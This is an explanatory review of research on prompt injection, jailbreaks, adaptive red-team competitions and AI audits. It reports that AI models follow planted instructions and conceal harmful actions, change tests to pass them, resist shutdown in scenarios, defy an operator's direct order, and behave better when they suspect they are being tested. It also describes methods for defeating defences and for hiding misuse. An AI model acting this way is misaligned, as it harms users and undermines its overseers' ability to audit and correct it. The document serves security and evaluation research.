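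Some misuse consists of requests that look innocuous one at a time. One example is distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on another model's answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, Anthropic accuses several Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its models. Each question may be an ordinary request for code or an explanation, and the campaign may be recognisable only from the number and pattern of questions. An attacker can also divide a hacking project into small programming tasks and spread them over several accounts. A scanner that reads one log at a time could miss such misuse entirely, so the provider has to connect the logs to detect it.

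### Success

Khodayari and colleagues tested how well the instructions from the web work. They chose 100 different instructions and asked 13 models to summarise the page each one came from. They gave each model every page in four formats: plain text, HTML code, the server's raw response, and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser renders it. People checked the answers from all 5,200 trials.

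The models obeyed the planted instruction in 81 trials, or 1.6%. Small models reading plain text had the highest rate of any group, at 8% on average, though an individual model may have done worse. The other groups obeyed 2.4% to 3.4% of the time when reading plain text. Plain text was the riskiest format because it removes the signs that an instruction was hidden, such as the code that made it invisible.

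Some attacks failed for reasons other than the model resisting them. With the raw responses, 25.8% of trials ended in an error, mainly because the page was too long for the model. Converting a page to plain text removes the HTTP headers, so a model that read only the text could not have followed an instruction placed there. In six trials, however, the model pointed out the planted instruction and still followed it.

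All the trials used a single request for a summary, without tools. They show how often text from the web can change what a model writes, but not how often an agent would buy the running shoes.

Jailbreaks in WildChat succeeded much more often. The seven prominent prompts worked between 16% and 71% of the time, and about 52% of the time over all their uses. Zhao and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if either classifier flagged the reply, which is a looser standard than useful help with a crime. People also tend to keep using prompts that work, which raises the average. The models have changed since then, and the share of toxic replies fell sharply after an OpenAI update in June 2023.

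Neither figure is directly comparable to Dreadnode's 85% for Llama Scout. Dreadnode's attacker had many attempts at each goal and adapted to the replies, while each web page trial tested one fixed instruction not written for any particular model. The threat reports include real successes, such as the breaches CyberScoop mentions that are linked to the hacking group ShinyHunters, but nobody can calculate a success rate from them without knowing how many attempts failed.

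### Real applications in a controlled test

Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks*, give a reason not to assume that web instructions pose little danger because most are crudely worded. They compared 30 real applications, using the standing instructions of custom chatbots that developers had built on ChatGPT, with seven tasks common in laboratory research, such as classifying a text. They combined each of these 37 applications and tasks with 185 tasks that an attacker might want done and 21 ways of telling the model to do them, which made 143,745 queries.

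On Llama 3 8B, attacks succeeded 32.0% of the time against the real applications and 11.9% against the laboratory tasks. The most vulnerable application had a success rate of 66%. Cui and colleagues attribute the gap to the breadth of real applications. A model told only to classify a text can detect that a request for a poem is out of place, but a general travel adviser or companion accepts all kinds of requests, so a planted one can look like the user's own.

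The team also measured how much of the model's attention went to the original instructions. For one type of attack, this score fell from 0.69 to 0.36 in the real applications and from 0.63 to 0.36 in the laboratory tasks. They use the larger fall in the real applications to explain why those were more vulnerable. This explanation is only partial, because the attacks left both groups with almost the same score, yet their success rates differed nearly threefold.

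Simple attack wordings succeeded 39.7% of the time on the same model, while complex ones, including elaborate role-plays and computer-optimised strings, succeeded 24.6% of the time. Developers have probably trained models to recognise such tricks, whereas a short instruction resembles an ordinary request. These are averages over five simple and 16 complex wordings, but an attacker needs only the best one. The planted task mattered even more than the wording. Harmless tasks succeeded 48.4% of the time, compared with 13.3% for tasks that broke the model provider's rules.

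An audit that pairs narrow tasks with elaborate attacks could therefore underestimate the risk. The size of the gap between laboratory and real use is less certain, because Cui and colleagues ran the applications' instructions on models they chose, without tools, and did not attack any live product. The three main models were Llama 3, Mixtral and GPT-4o-mini, all from 2024, and GPT-4o-mini was much more resistant than the other two. The study also counted an attack as successful if the reply merely addressed the planted task and did not refuse it, which is a mild failure when the answer is harmless and the application is meant to answer almost anything.

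### What the records leave out

The web searches could find only attacks that resemble known ones. Google, Khodayari and colleagues, and Forcepoint, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, all started from familiar phrases. Many of those phrases were variations on a command to abandon the task, which partly explains the finding that 99% of instructions tell the model to do so. The search method may also partly explain the small number of templates. These searches would miss a message that simply supplies a false recipient, as in AgentRedBench, because it contains none of the familiar phrases. They would also miss many of the encoded instructions on the scam page described by Unit 42 if the page contained no others.

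Khodayari and colleagues therefore call their count a lower bound. They list other gaps: instructions in other languages, instructions inside images, and sites that show an instruction only to certain AI agents and a harmless page to everyone else.

Common Crawl also skips pages behind a login, including most social media. It contains no private email or internal company documents, which are what the email assistant reads. An attacker who wants a particular contract would write to its owner and has no reason to publish the instruction on a website. The mix of attack types on the web therefore cannot represent the mix in the email company's traffic, and weighting an audit's results by it could give a figure that looks realistic but is badly wrong.

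Changes over time are also uncertain. Google reports that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026 and takes this as a sign of growing interest, but its report doesn't give the numbers needed to rule out other explanations. A rise from 25 pages to 33 could easily be chance, whereas a rise from 1,000 to 1,320 is unlikely to be. Even the larger rise could come from a single large site, because one site can hold many copies of the same template.

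Successful attacks may be missing from the record because the victims never noticed them, as in the email audit, or because companies noticed them but chose not to disclose them. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which an attack like the one on the scam page it reported fooled an ad reviewer in actual use, but those who run such reviewers are more likely to know of one.

WildChat probably overrepresents people testing the rules for fun and underrepresents people with something to hide. *JailbreakHunter* (2024) notes that anonymous public services typically attract more jailbreak attempts than commercial platforms. But every WildChat user had agreed to the release of their conversations, which would discourage anyone planning a serious crime.

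Company threat reports emphasize unusual cases instead. In a statement carried by the broadcaster WDBO, Anthropic said the cases in its September report were the most notable and novel it had found and "aren't typical misuse." The analysis of 832 accounts is broader, but it covers only people Anthropic caught. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists the company's sources of leads as detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. An attacker whose requests all looked harmless, and whom no partner reported, would appear in neither publication.

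## What attackers who adapt achieve

People who plant instructions on web pages rarely learn whether any model followed them, and most of what they write is crude. An attacker who can see the target's responses does much better. An audit that sends the same attacks every time cannot measure how much an attacker gains from seeing those responses.

Suppose the auditor of the email assistant keeps a set of 500 attack messages and runs it after every update. The company's developers see which messages succeed and retrain the model or adjust its filters to block them. After a few updates, the success rate is close to zero. The assistant may now resist attacks in general, or it may resist only those 500, and the fixed set cannot show which. An attacker who wants a customer's contract can open his own account, revise a message there until it works, and then send the victim a single email.

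Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how much language models gain as attackers by revising their attacks. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked themselves and one another in 21 scenarios, with up to 15 rounds per battle. The attacker saw all earlier replies, while the target started afresh each round. In the first round, attacks never succeeded against Opus or GPT-5.4 and succeeded in 1% of battles against Gemini. Within 15 rounds, they succeeded in 7.9% of battles against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini.

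Part of that gap exists because the team had revised its scenarios to let attacks develop over several rounds. Having 15 attempts would also help an attacker who learned nothing from them. A smaller experiment on three scenarios separated the effect of learning from that of repetition. Attackers that could read their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 battles, while attackers with 15 attempts but no memory of them won none of 36.

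### Defences that passed fixed tests

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original studies had reported attack success rates near zero, typically using fixed sets of attacks or automated attackers that had not been adapted to the defence. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose an attack method suited to each defence and gave it a large budget. Attack success rates rose above 90% for most of the 12 defences.

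On AgentDojo, the team compared a standard attack template with an automated search that could query the target up to 800 times per scenario. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against some of the defences.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: fixed | GPT-5 Mini: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks off trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
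| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PIGuard (a separate detector) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (runs the agent twice and compares) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed template never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. An auditor who relied on it would have concluded that the model needed no protection, and could not have told which defences helped. Some defences did help against the search, including PIGuard, which cut the search's success rate from 75% to 49% but also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 72% to 54%.

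The attackers had some advantages that an outsider would lack. Against detectors, for example, the search received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. The team also left out designs in which the agent fixes its plan before reading any outside text, because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. The study therefore provides no evidence that these designs fail, although they do restrict what an agent can do.

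Later studies found the same gap between fixed and adaptive tests. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), defences that stopped most fixed attacks failed up to 50% of the time against adaptive ones. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran an attacker model for hundreds of rounds against nine defence setups to try to make the target reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter written in ordinary program code, which checked each reply before delivery, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This kind of filter works better for a known secret, such as a password, than for a harmful action that could take many forms.

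### Three public competitions

Three large competitions recorded what people achieve when they can revise their attacks. Gray Swan, which runs an online arena for attacks on AI models, held one with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that Microsoft researchers organised around a simulated email assistant. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers Gray Swan's later Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, designed with government institutes and several AI companies.

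| | 2025 agent competition | LLMail-Inject | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contestants | almost 2,000 | 839 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 2 | 13 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 461,640 | 271,588 |
| Success per attempt | 3.4% | 0.8% (main phase) | 3.2% |

In the 2025 competition, contestants tried to make agents with simulated tools break their rules in 44 scenarios, for instance by leaking private data. They succeeded more than 62,000 times and got every model to commit every kind of violation. The paper also reports an overall success rate of 12.7%, apparently calculated per user session, which can contain several attempts. By that measure, instructions planted in outside material succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct requests.

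LLMail-Inject is the closest match to the audit of the email assistant. For each attempt, a contestant wrote one email, which had to reach the assistant, get past the defences and make the assistant send a message with the right content to the right address. Contestants knew which defences they faced and learned after each attempt which steps had worked, but they could not see the assistant's reply. Together they wrote 208,095 different prompts.

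Only 0.8% of submissions in the main phase passed every step, but many teams eventually succeeded. One task required stealing a figure from another email in the mailbox. With GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, 60% of the teams that tried this task beat a text classifier, 32% beat a language-model detector, and 17% beat all the defences combined. Across all tasks, successful teams made an average of 89 submissions before they first beat the classifier and 506 before they first beat the detector.

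The organisers also adapted, strengthening the defences for a second phase and blocking close variants of earlier attacks. No submission then beat GPT-4o-mini with every defence in place. The original text classifier detected only 43% of the working attacks from the second phase, down from 60% in the main phase. The organisers changed several defences at once, so the contest doesn't show which change mattered most.

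In most of its 41 scenarios, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and also concealed it from the user, as the email assistant did when it left the forwarded contract out of its summary. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also met the conditions on its reply.

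A model can have many weaknesses even if few attempts succeed. Contestants successfully attacked Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results. For every model, the number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign of levelling off.

Success rates per attempt also depend on who attacks and what they have already learned. In a separate contest that Nasr and colleagues held, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence, but 23.8% succeeded in the same scenario with the PromptGuard detector added. It is more likely that the two challenges drew different contestants, or that some contestants brought a working attack from one to the other, than that the detector made the model weaker.

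### How far successful attacks carry over

Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the Arena on all 13 models and two others. Of these attacks, 2.5% worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% worked on the open model Qwen3 VL 235B. The 44 attacks in the sample that had originally succeeded against Opus worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none of the attacks that had originally succeeded against Qwen worked on Opus.

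*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) concludes that an attacker who breaks the most robust model can probably break all of them. This slightly overstates what any single attack can do, since it would still fail on a given model between about a fifth and a half of the time. The sample of 44 is small, and contestants could reuse an attack from one model on the next, which may have inflated the transfer rates. Still, Jain and colleagues found a similar asymmetry when they replayed winning sequences of attacks. Sequences from battles against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 trials, while those from battles against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only six of 114. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* puts the share of attacks that transferred between models in the 2025 competition at 15% to 50%.

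Attacks also carry over between tasks. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks in the Arena, all written by a single contestant, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. AgentBeats Security Arena, a competition in which 22 teams built attacking and defending agents on the same small open model, also used Jain and colleagues' scenarios. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* sorts 1,433 winning attacks from that competition into ten groups by their style of persuasion. Four groups contained 46% of the attacks and together won in 14 of the 21 scenarios. Attacks in each of the other six groups succeeded mostly in one scenario.

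An auditor can therefore test many products and still try only a few kinds of attack. One email-sorting scenario in the competition was vulnerable to three different kinds, and a thousand more attempts of one kind would have missed the other two. About 9% of the winning attacks were nearly identical to one that failed, so one message's failure is weak evidence that a slightly different version will fail too.

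The competition also shows how attackers can overfit to a fixed set of scenarios. One team's agent recognised the public scenarios and chose a specialised attack for each. The agent fell at least 13 places when the organisers switched to scenarios the teams had not seen. A team with a general method rose at least 13 places.

### People and automated attackers on the same targets

Nasr and colleagues directly compared human attackers with an automated search. Their contest drew more than 500 participants and offered $20,000 in prizes. The contestants and the search attacked the same targets in 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one contestant succeeded in every combination, while the search succeeded in 20, or 69%. The contestants as a group also needed fewer queries.

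This comparison sets one run of a program against as many as several hundred people, and a success by any one of them counted for the whole group. Only three contestants attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the program did better than the other two. The program therefore did about as well as a committed individual, though worse than the crowd as a whole, and several independent runs might have narrowed that gap. The team noticed no completely new strategies among the program's successful attacks.

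Attacker models sometimes refuse to write an attack, as Dreadnode also found, so Jain and colleagues regard their benchmark as a complement to human testing. Using three attacker models together, they found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many different successful inputs as with the best one alone, though they also ran three times as many battles.

Automated attacks can also draw on human ideas. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 list the methods behind successful contest entries and write 500 new attacks from the list. Without revision, 18% succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and 2% against GPT-5.2. Some contestants already use models to write their attacks. One told Gray Swan that Claude had written a winning prompt of more than 4,000 words. "Human" results from recent contests therefore include some machine writing. However, of 15 professional red-teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025),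 11 had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on those available.

### Newer models and stronger attackers

Models have become harder to attack since these contests. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in July 2026, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If that risk had been the same in every case and independent across attempts, 15 attempts would have succeeded in 38% of cases rather than 20.0%, so Sol's weaknesses were probably concentrated in certain cases.

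Several automated attackers now find no successful attacks. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), two methods that train an attacker model by reinforcement learning found none against frontier models, so they had no successes to learn from. *RAISED* (2026) had the same problem when testing its own defence with one of these methods. The attacker may have been too weak, and *RAISED* warns that a failed run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

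*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes a stronger adaptive attack. The paper reports that attacks from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude, and suggests that human red teaming may be close to its limit. That figure comes from replaying a fixed set of recorded attacks, so it doesn't show that the contestants who wrote them would fail if they could attack the new models directly.

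The new attacker consists of teams of AI agents that work on the same target, share notes and see one another's best attempts. The study reports that these teams can reliably get even the most robust models tested to follow planted instructions, and that all targets became easier to break as the attacking model became more capable. This is the best evidence so far that automated attackers can succeed where recorded human attacks fail.

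This result has limits. The planted instructions asked for random, harmless tool calls, so a model's caution about harmful acts gave it no protection. Cui and colleagues likewise found that harmless planted tasks were much easier to achieve than forbidden ones. The Gemini models also ran without their external protections. Because the agents stop as soon as they find one attack that works, the study measures whether a weakness exists, not how often an ordinary attempt would exploit it.

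### Contestants and real attackers

Contestants in the Arena saw the conversation leading up to the attack and knew the exact action they had to cause. Most real attackers would have to find out what tools the agent has and what it is doing. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to attacks of this type, and say the rates do not measure how often real attacks occur.

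Contestants also didn't have to choose a victim, make a profit or worry about arrest. The Arena's $40,000 prize pool came to less than $5 per successful attack, which would hardly make a real theft worth the risk. Contestants lost only time when an attempt failed, whereas a provider may notice repeated attacks and close the attacker's account. In a related test by Jain and colleagues, attackers' success rate fell from 57% to 31% when the target retained a memory of earlier rounds.

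Prizes also influence which attacks contestants write. The 2025 competition paid partly for the number of successes, which encouraged contestants to reuse whatever worked. Nasr and colleagues deducted points for length, which favoured short messages. Neither rule matches the incentives of someone trying to steal a contract. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a broader objection, that red teaming cannot effectively assess the harms of AI in human settings. That objection is based partly on a public exercise at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023.

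Nasr and colleagues would reply that a security test should measure what the strongest attacker can do. They follow a rule that goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, which is to assume that the enemy knows how the system works. NIST, the American standards agency, similarly calls competitions a unique way to assess security under adversarial pressure.

A defence should be judged against skilled attackers, partly because unskilled ones can use an attack that works once a skilled attacker has published it. Many WildChat users copied their jailbreaks from others, and one Arena contestant's template worked in half the scenarios.

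The strongest-attacker view also weakens the claim that contest results are an upper bound. The Arena's contestants had three weeks, one place to put their text and an average of $86 each in prize money. A criminal group or an intelligence service with a valuable target could spend far more.

Contest results are relevant to the email company's threat model, which allows the stranger one message, although they can't be used to predict the number of leaks per month. If the stranger can first practise on his own account, the success rate of first attempts doesn't apply to him. In the Arena, attacks that had broken a Claude or GPT model worked again on the same model at least half the time. His success rate might be lower than that, because the victim's mailbox would differ from the one he practised on, but it would probably be much higher than if he were writing his first attack.

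## Whether the model can tell a test from real use

Even a skilful attack makes a system look safer than it is if the target recognises the test and behaves better than it would with a real customer. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes for real and in 1% of those it takes for tests. If it recognises half of an auditor's runs as tests, the audit records a rate of 5.5%, although customers would experience a rate of 10%. Deleting the runs in which the model mentions a test corrects only part of the error. If the model mentions a test in half of the runs it recognises, the remaining runs give a rate of 7%.

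Models sometimes say that they may be in a test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues gave several models simulated research work at an AI company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases when it could reason first and in 26.5% when it could not. For a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 17.1% and 12.7%. A model that mentions a test may not believe it is in one, and the models often went on to treat the work as real. But frequent mentions can make an audit unusable. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intend) because the model voiced suspicion too often for the results to be reliable.

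### Clues in the surroundings and in the task

Souly and colleagues distinguish clues in the environment from clues in the task. If all twenty messages in the email assistant's mock mailbox arrived in the same minute, that would be an environmental clue. Petri's auditor model, which invents everything the target sees, leaves many clues of this kind, such as suspiciously convenient tools, fake-looking results and user messages that don't read as if real users wrote them.

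Clues in the task come from events in the scenario, such as an assistant suddenly gaining unusual authority or learning of a crime. Auditors can remove most clues in the environment with enough work, but they often cannot remove those in the task. Anthropic points out that this is because many of Petri's seed instructions rely on them to provoke the behaviour under test.

Souly and colleagues argue that clues in the task need not invalidate a test. If the same tasks are equally common in real use, they will raise the same suspicion there, so the test remains representative. This argument works fairly well for the email assistant, since an attacker's planted instruction looks as out of place as the auditor's. It works less well for the sabotage of safety research at an AI company, because few models have encountered that situation in real use.

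### Three ways to measure recognition

The most direct measure is *stated suspicion*. A scanner searches the target's reasoning and replies for explicit remarks that the situation may be a test. The result is a lower bound on how often the model recognises a test, because it can do so without writing it down. Souly and colleagues recorded no such remarks from GPT-5, but they had no access to its reasoning.

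The scanner can also miss remarks that are in the log. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges with one author's ratings of 65 logs. Claude Opus 5 agreed better with the human ratings when it scored suspicion alone (a rank correlation of 0.82) than when it used Petri's default method of scoring all of its roughly 40 dimensions at once (0.76). With the default method, its scores were also about one point too low on the ten-point scale. GPT-5.4 reached only 0.16 with that method, so an audit that relied on it would have barely measured suspicion.

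For an *after-the-fact realism rating*, a judge reads the finished log and rates it from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly real). The rating does not depend on what the target wrote about its situation. Nobody knows how well calibrated these ratings are. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) had Sonnet 4.5 rate real working sessions, and it confidently classified some as tests. A low rating for an audit log therefore means little until the auditor knows how real logs are rated.

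The *realism win rate* measures how realistic a test log looks next to real ones. A judge receives the test log and one real log and picks the one that looks more real. The auditor repeats this with a whole set of real logs and calculates the share of pairs in which the judge picks the test log. The win rate is 50% if the judge cannot tell the two kinds apart and 0% if it always can. Because the judge is told that one of the two logs is a test, its success rate is probably closer to an upper limit on how often a target would recognize a test unprompted.

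### Audits with real prompts, tools and code

Kissane and colleagues used this measure to find out whether real materials make audits more convincing. They gave Petri's auditor model a library of real system messages, tool definitions and codebases to copy or adapt. The audits looked for *reward hacking*, in which a model satisfies the measure of success without doing the work. The target had to fix a bug so that the program passed its tests, but one test was impossible to pass. The user had told the target not to change the tests, so changing them counted as cheating.

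The team ran five such scenarios ten times each, with Sonnet 4.5 as auditor, target and judge. The average win rate against real sessions with the coding agent Claude Code rose from 4.6% in ordinary Petri to 32.8% with the full library. Judging by its reasoning, part of the cause was that the judge rejected far fewer logs for being "too clean". But it found slightly more inconsistencies in the tool results, probably because the auditor had a more complicated codebase to keep track of.

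The rate of cheating did not change significantly. Sonnet 4.5 may cheat equally often whether or not it suspects a test, or the improved audits may still have been too easy to recognise. Kissane and colleagues suggest that some models might change their behaviour only when they are more than 99% sure of their situation. Fifty audits from five scenarios could also be too few to detect a moderate change. With the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the target, the more realistic audits produced slightly more cheating, but the margins of error were wide.

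Real materials helped much less when the task itself looked like a test. In another scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 learned that a newer model was about to replace it and had the chance to prevent its shutdown. The win rate was near 0% with the library alone, 15.0% with a more detailed and plausible seed instruction, and 19.3% with both. The library also did little for ordinary chat. In tests of whether a model flatters its user, giving the auditor model real messages from WildChat hardly made the messages it wrote look more genuine. An auditor who tests a chatbot with jailbreaks has the same problem, since the attack consists entirely of user messages.

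### Real conversations that look like tests

For the shutdown scenario, the comparison set contained Claude Code sessions, harmful WildChat conversations, and WildChat conversations with users in unusual or vulnerable situations. Kissane and colleagues also compared these real logs with one another. As judge, Sonnet 4.5 rated the harmful conversations least realistic and the coding sessions most realistic. All the logs were real, so their content influenced its ratings. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias.

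A genuine attack may look like an evaluation. If an auditor compares attack logs with ordinary customer sessions, even a recording of a real theft would probably be judged less realistic in most comparisons, so a low win rate would not show that the auditor had built the test mailbox badly. A fairer comparison would use recorded attacks on similar assistants, but those recordings are much harder to obtain.

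Models seem less suspicious when answering a user than when judging logs. Given the opening messages of real harmful conversations, Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned a test in only about 1% of their replies. They may have had doubts they did not write down, but a model told that one of two logs is a test also has a reason to pick the stranger one.

### Presentation order and pairing

In a LessWrong post comparing ten Petri logs with ten technical conversations from WildChat, Menon showed that the win rate also depends on the order in which the auditor presents the logs. Sonnet 4.5 judged the test log more realistic 30 to 43 percentage points more often when it came second than when it came first. For Opus 4.5, the difference was 7 to 9 points. Sonnet wrote that one log "reads like a carefully constructed evaluation" when the log came first, but judged the same log to be genuine research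 work when it came second.

Showing every pair in both orders and averaging the results removes this bias, but the judges' choices between pairs still don't match their ratings of individual logs. When Menon had the same judges rate each log on its own, no test log scored higher than any real one, so the test logs should have won none of the comparisons. In pairs, with the order balanced, they won 28% to 45% with Sonnet 4.5 as judge and 4.4% to 7% with Opus 4.5.

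These results cast doubt on the 32.8% that Kissane and colleagues reported, because they also used Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. The increase from 4.6% to 32.8% is more reliable than either figure, since the same judge produced both. Menon also made logs with Kissane and colleagues' library and showed them to Opus 4.5 in a pilot of 50 comparisons. Opus 4.5 never picked the test log as the more realistic one, even when that log was in the favourable second position. But the test logs concerned shutdown and tampering with monitoring, so the task may have revealed that they were tests.

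Win rates can contradict one another. Ahlqvist and colleagues re-created 50 real coding tasks with ordinary Petri and with Dish, an add-on that runs the target inside a real coding agent. With Opus 4.7 as target and judge, the Dish logs beat the ordinary Petri logs in 59.2% of direct comparisons. But against the original sessions, the Dish logs won 13.6% of the time and the ordinary Petri logs won 15.8%. That gap is small, but the same reversal appeared in 13 of 250 individual comparisons. Apparently, a log can be convincing in some respects and unconvincing in others, and the judge may weigh these differently depending on the log it is compared with.

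### Attempts to make audits more realistic

Anthropic tested both changes in Petri 2.0, the filter that sends back implausible moves and the rewritten seeds, on ten target models. On Claude models, the filter alone reduced stated suspicion by a median of 37.2%, the new seeds alone by 21.7%, and both together by 47.3%. Most models misbehaved about as often as before. Several took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative, but this is weak evidence of better conduct because some targets overlooked the subtler opportunities to take such steps.

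Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) focused on the environment. They studied the requests that Claude Code sends and built a simulation of it with a detailed system message and a fixed set of tools. To test the environment separately from the task, they summarised coding tasks from AISI's own use of Claude Code, ran the same tasks in the simulation, and asked models to tell the simulated logs from the real ones. Most models did worse than chance, and the best, the Opus 4.5 preview, was right 62% of the time. Models still recognised the simulated sabotage scenarios as tests, often because of the high stakes. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* concludes that the simulation removed most of the clues in the environment but not those in the task.

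Souly and colleagues tested four models, and none sabotaged the research. This is limited evidence of good conduct, because a model might sabotage its work only when it is confident that it won't be caught, and these models could often tell that the scenario was unusual.

Ahlqvist and colleagues tested Dish and a new method called *critique refinement*, which uses the target model to make its own test more realistic. In the main version, the auditor model drafts four possible next moves. A copy of the target criticises anything in each draft that looks like a test, the auditor rewrites the draft, and the copy picks the more realistic version. This cycle runs twice. The copy then compares the four resulting moves in a knockout tournament, and the winner goes into the conversation.

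The table gives the realism win rates for critique refinement on 149 general seeds and for Dish on 24 coding seeds.

| Target | General seeds: ordinary Petri | General seeds: critique refinement | Coding seeds: ordinary Petri | Coding seeds: Dish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

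Dish's improvements were statistically significant only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Dish left stated suspicion roughly unchanged, which would make sense if the targets were reacting to the task, since most of the coding seeds involved dramatic situations, such as a chance for the model to copy itself to another machine. Critique refinement did reduce stated suspicion. Using both methods gave the highest win rate on the coding seeds for every target, but for GPT-5.5 this was only 9%.

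Even with ordinary tasks, the newer models could usually identify the simulation. When audits began with the first message of a real coding session, neither method alone raised the win rate to 20% on Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. The best model in the UK study mistook the simulated log for the real one 38% of the time. The studies used different simulations and questions, but the comparison suggests that a simulation realistic enough for one generation of models may not be realistic enough for the next.

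Critique refinement has drawbacks besides the computing time it takes. The auditor model strays further from its seed instruction, especially when GPT-5.5 supplies the criticism, because an ordinary conversation always looks more realistic than one containing a test. The method also gives a copy of the target some control over the test. The copy could help the target pass by recommending harmless scenarios or leaving a sign that the target would recognise. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no indication of this, but did not investigate it specifically.

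Other researchers start from real sessions, so the auditor model has less to invent. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) continues public recordings of ordinary coding work and compares this with two similar methods. One, LURE, replays a real session and adds a single request at the end to test the model's conduct. Anthropic describes the other in its system card for Claude Mythos 5, the report it published with the model. Those audits begin with selected internal Claude Code sessions. The earlier part of the log is genuine in these methods, but the added request can still look out of place.

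### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 report that Claude models misbehave more when researchers reduce their awareness of being tested. If so, ordinary audits of these models would understate the risk. But the effect doesn't appear in every model. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite a study of Gemini agents by Lindner and colleagues, in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to almost nothing.

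Ahlqvist and colleagues' results also differ between models. With critique refinement, Petri's score for concerning behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for GPT-5.5. Sonnet 4.6 clearly went along with a harmful request or a user's false view in 19 logs, up from 4. GPT-5.5 took a drastic step on its own initiative in 5 logs, down from 13.

It is doubtful that suspicion explains these changes, because the refined audits also posed different tests. One seed makes the target a shopping assistant on an illegal drug market. In the ordinary audit, the system message said this openly, the user bluntly asked for a drug, and every target refused. In the refined audit, the system message resembled one for normal shop software, and the user wrote like a regular customer. Sonnet 4.6 produced a ranked list of sellers and said only in the next turn that it should have stopped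 at the first message. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 still refused. Sonnet 4.6 may have complied because it no longer suspected a test, or simply because it was slower to recognise the harm.

GPT-5.5 improved for a similar reason: the refined audit removed the situation in which it had overstepped its authority. In one ordinary audit, it monitored a power station, found falsified emissions figures, and alerted the regulator against a direct order. In the refined audit, nobody gave it such an order, the plant had not exceeded any limit, and a manager was available, so it reported the problem internally.

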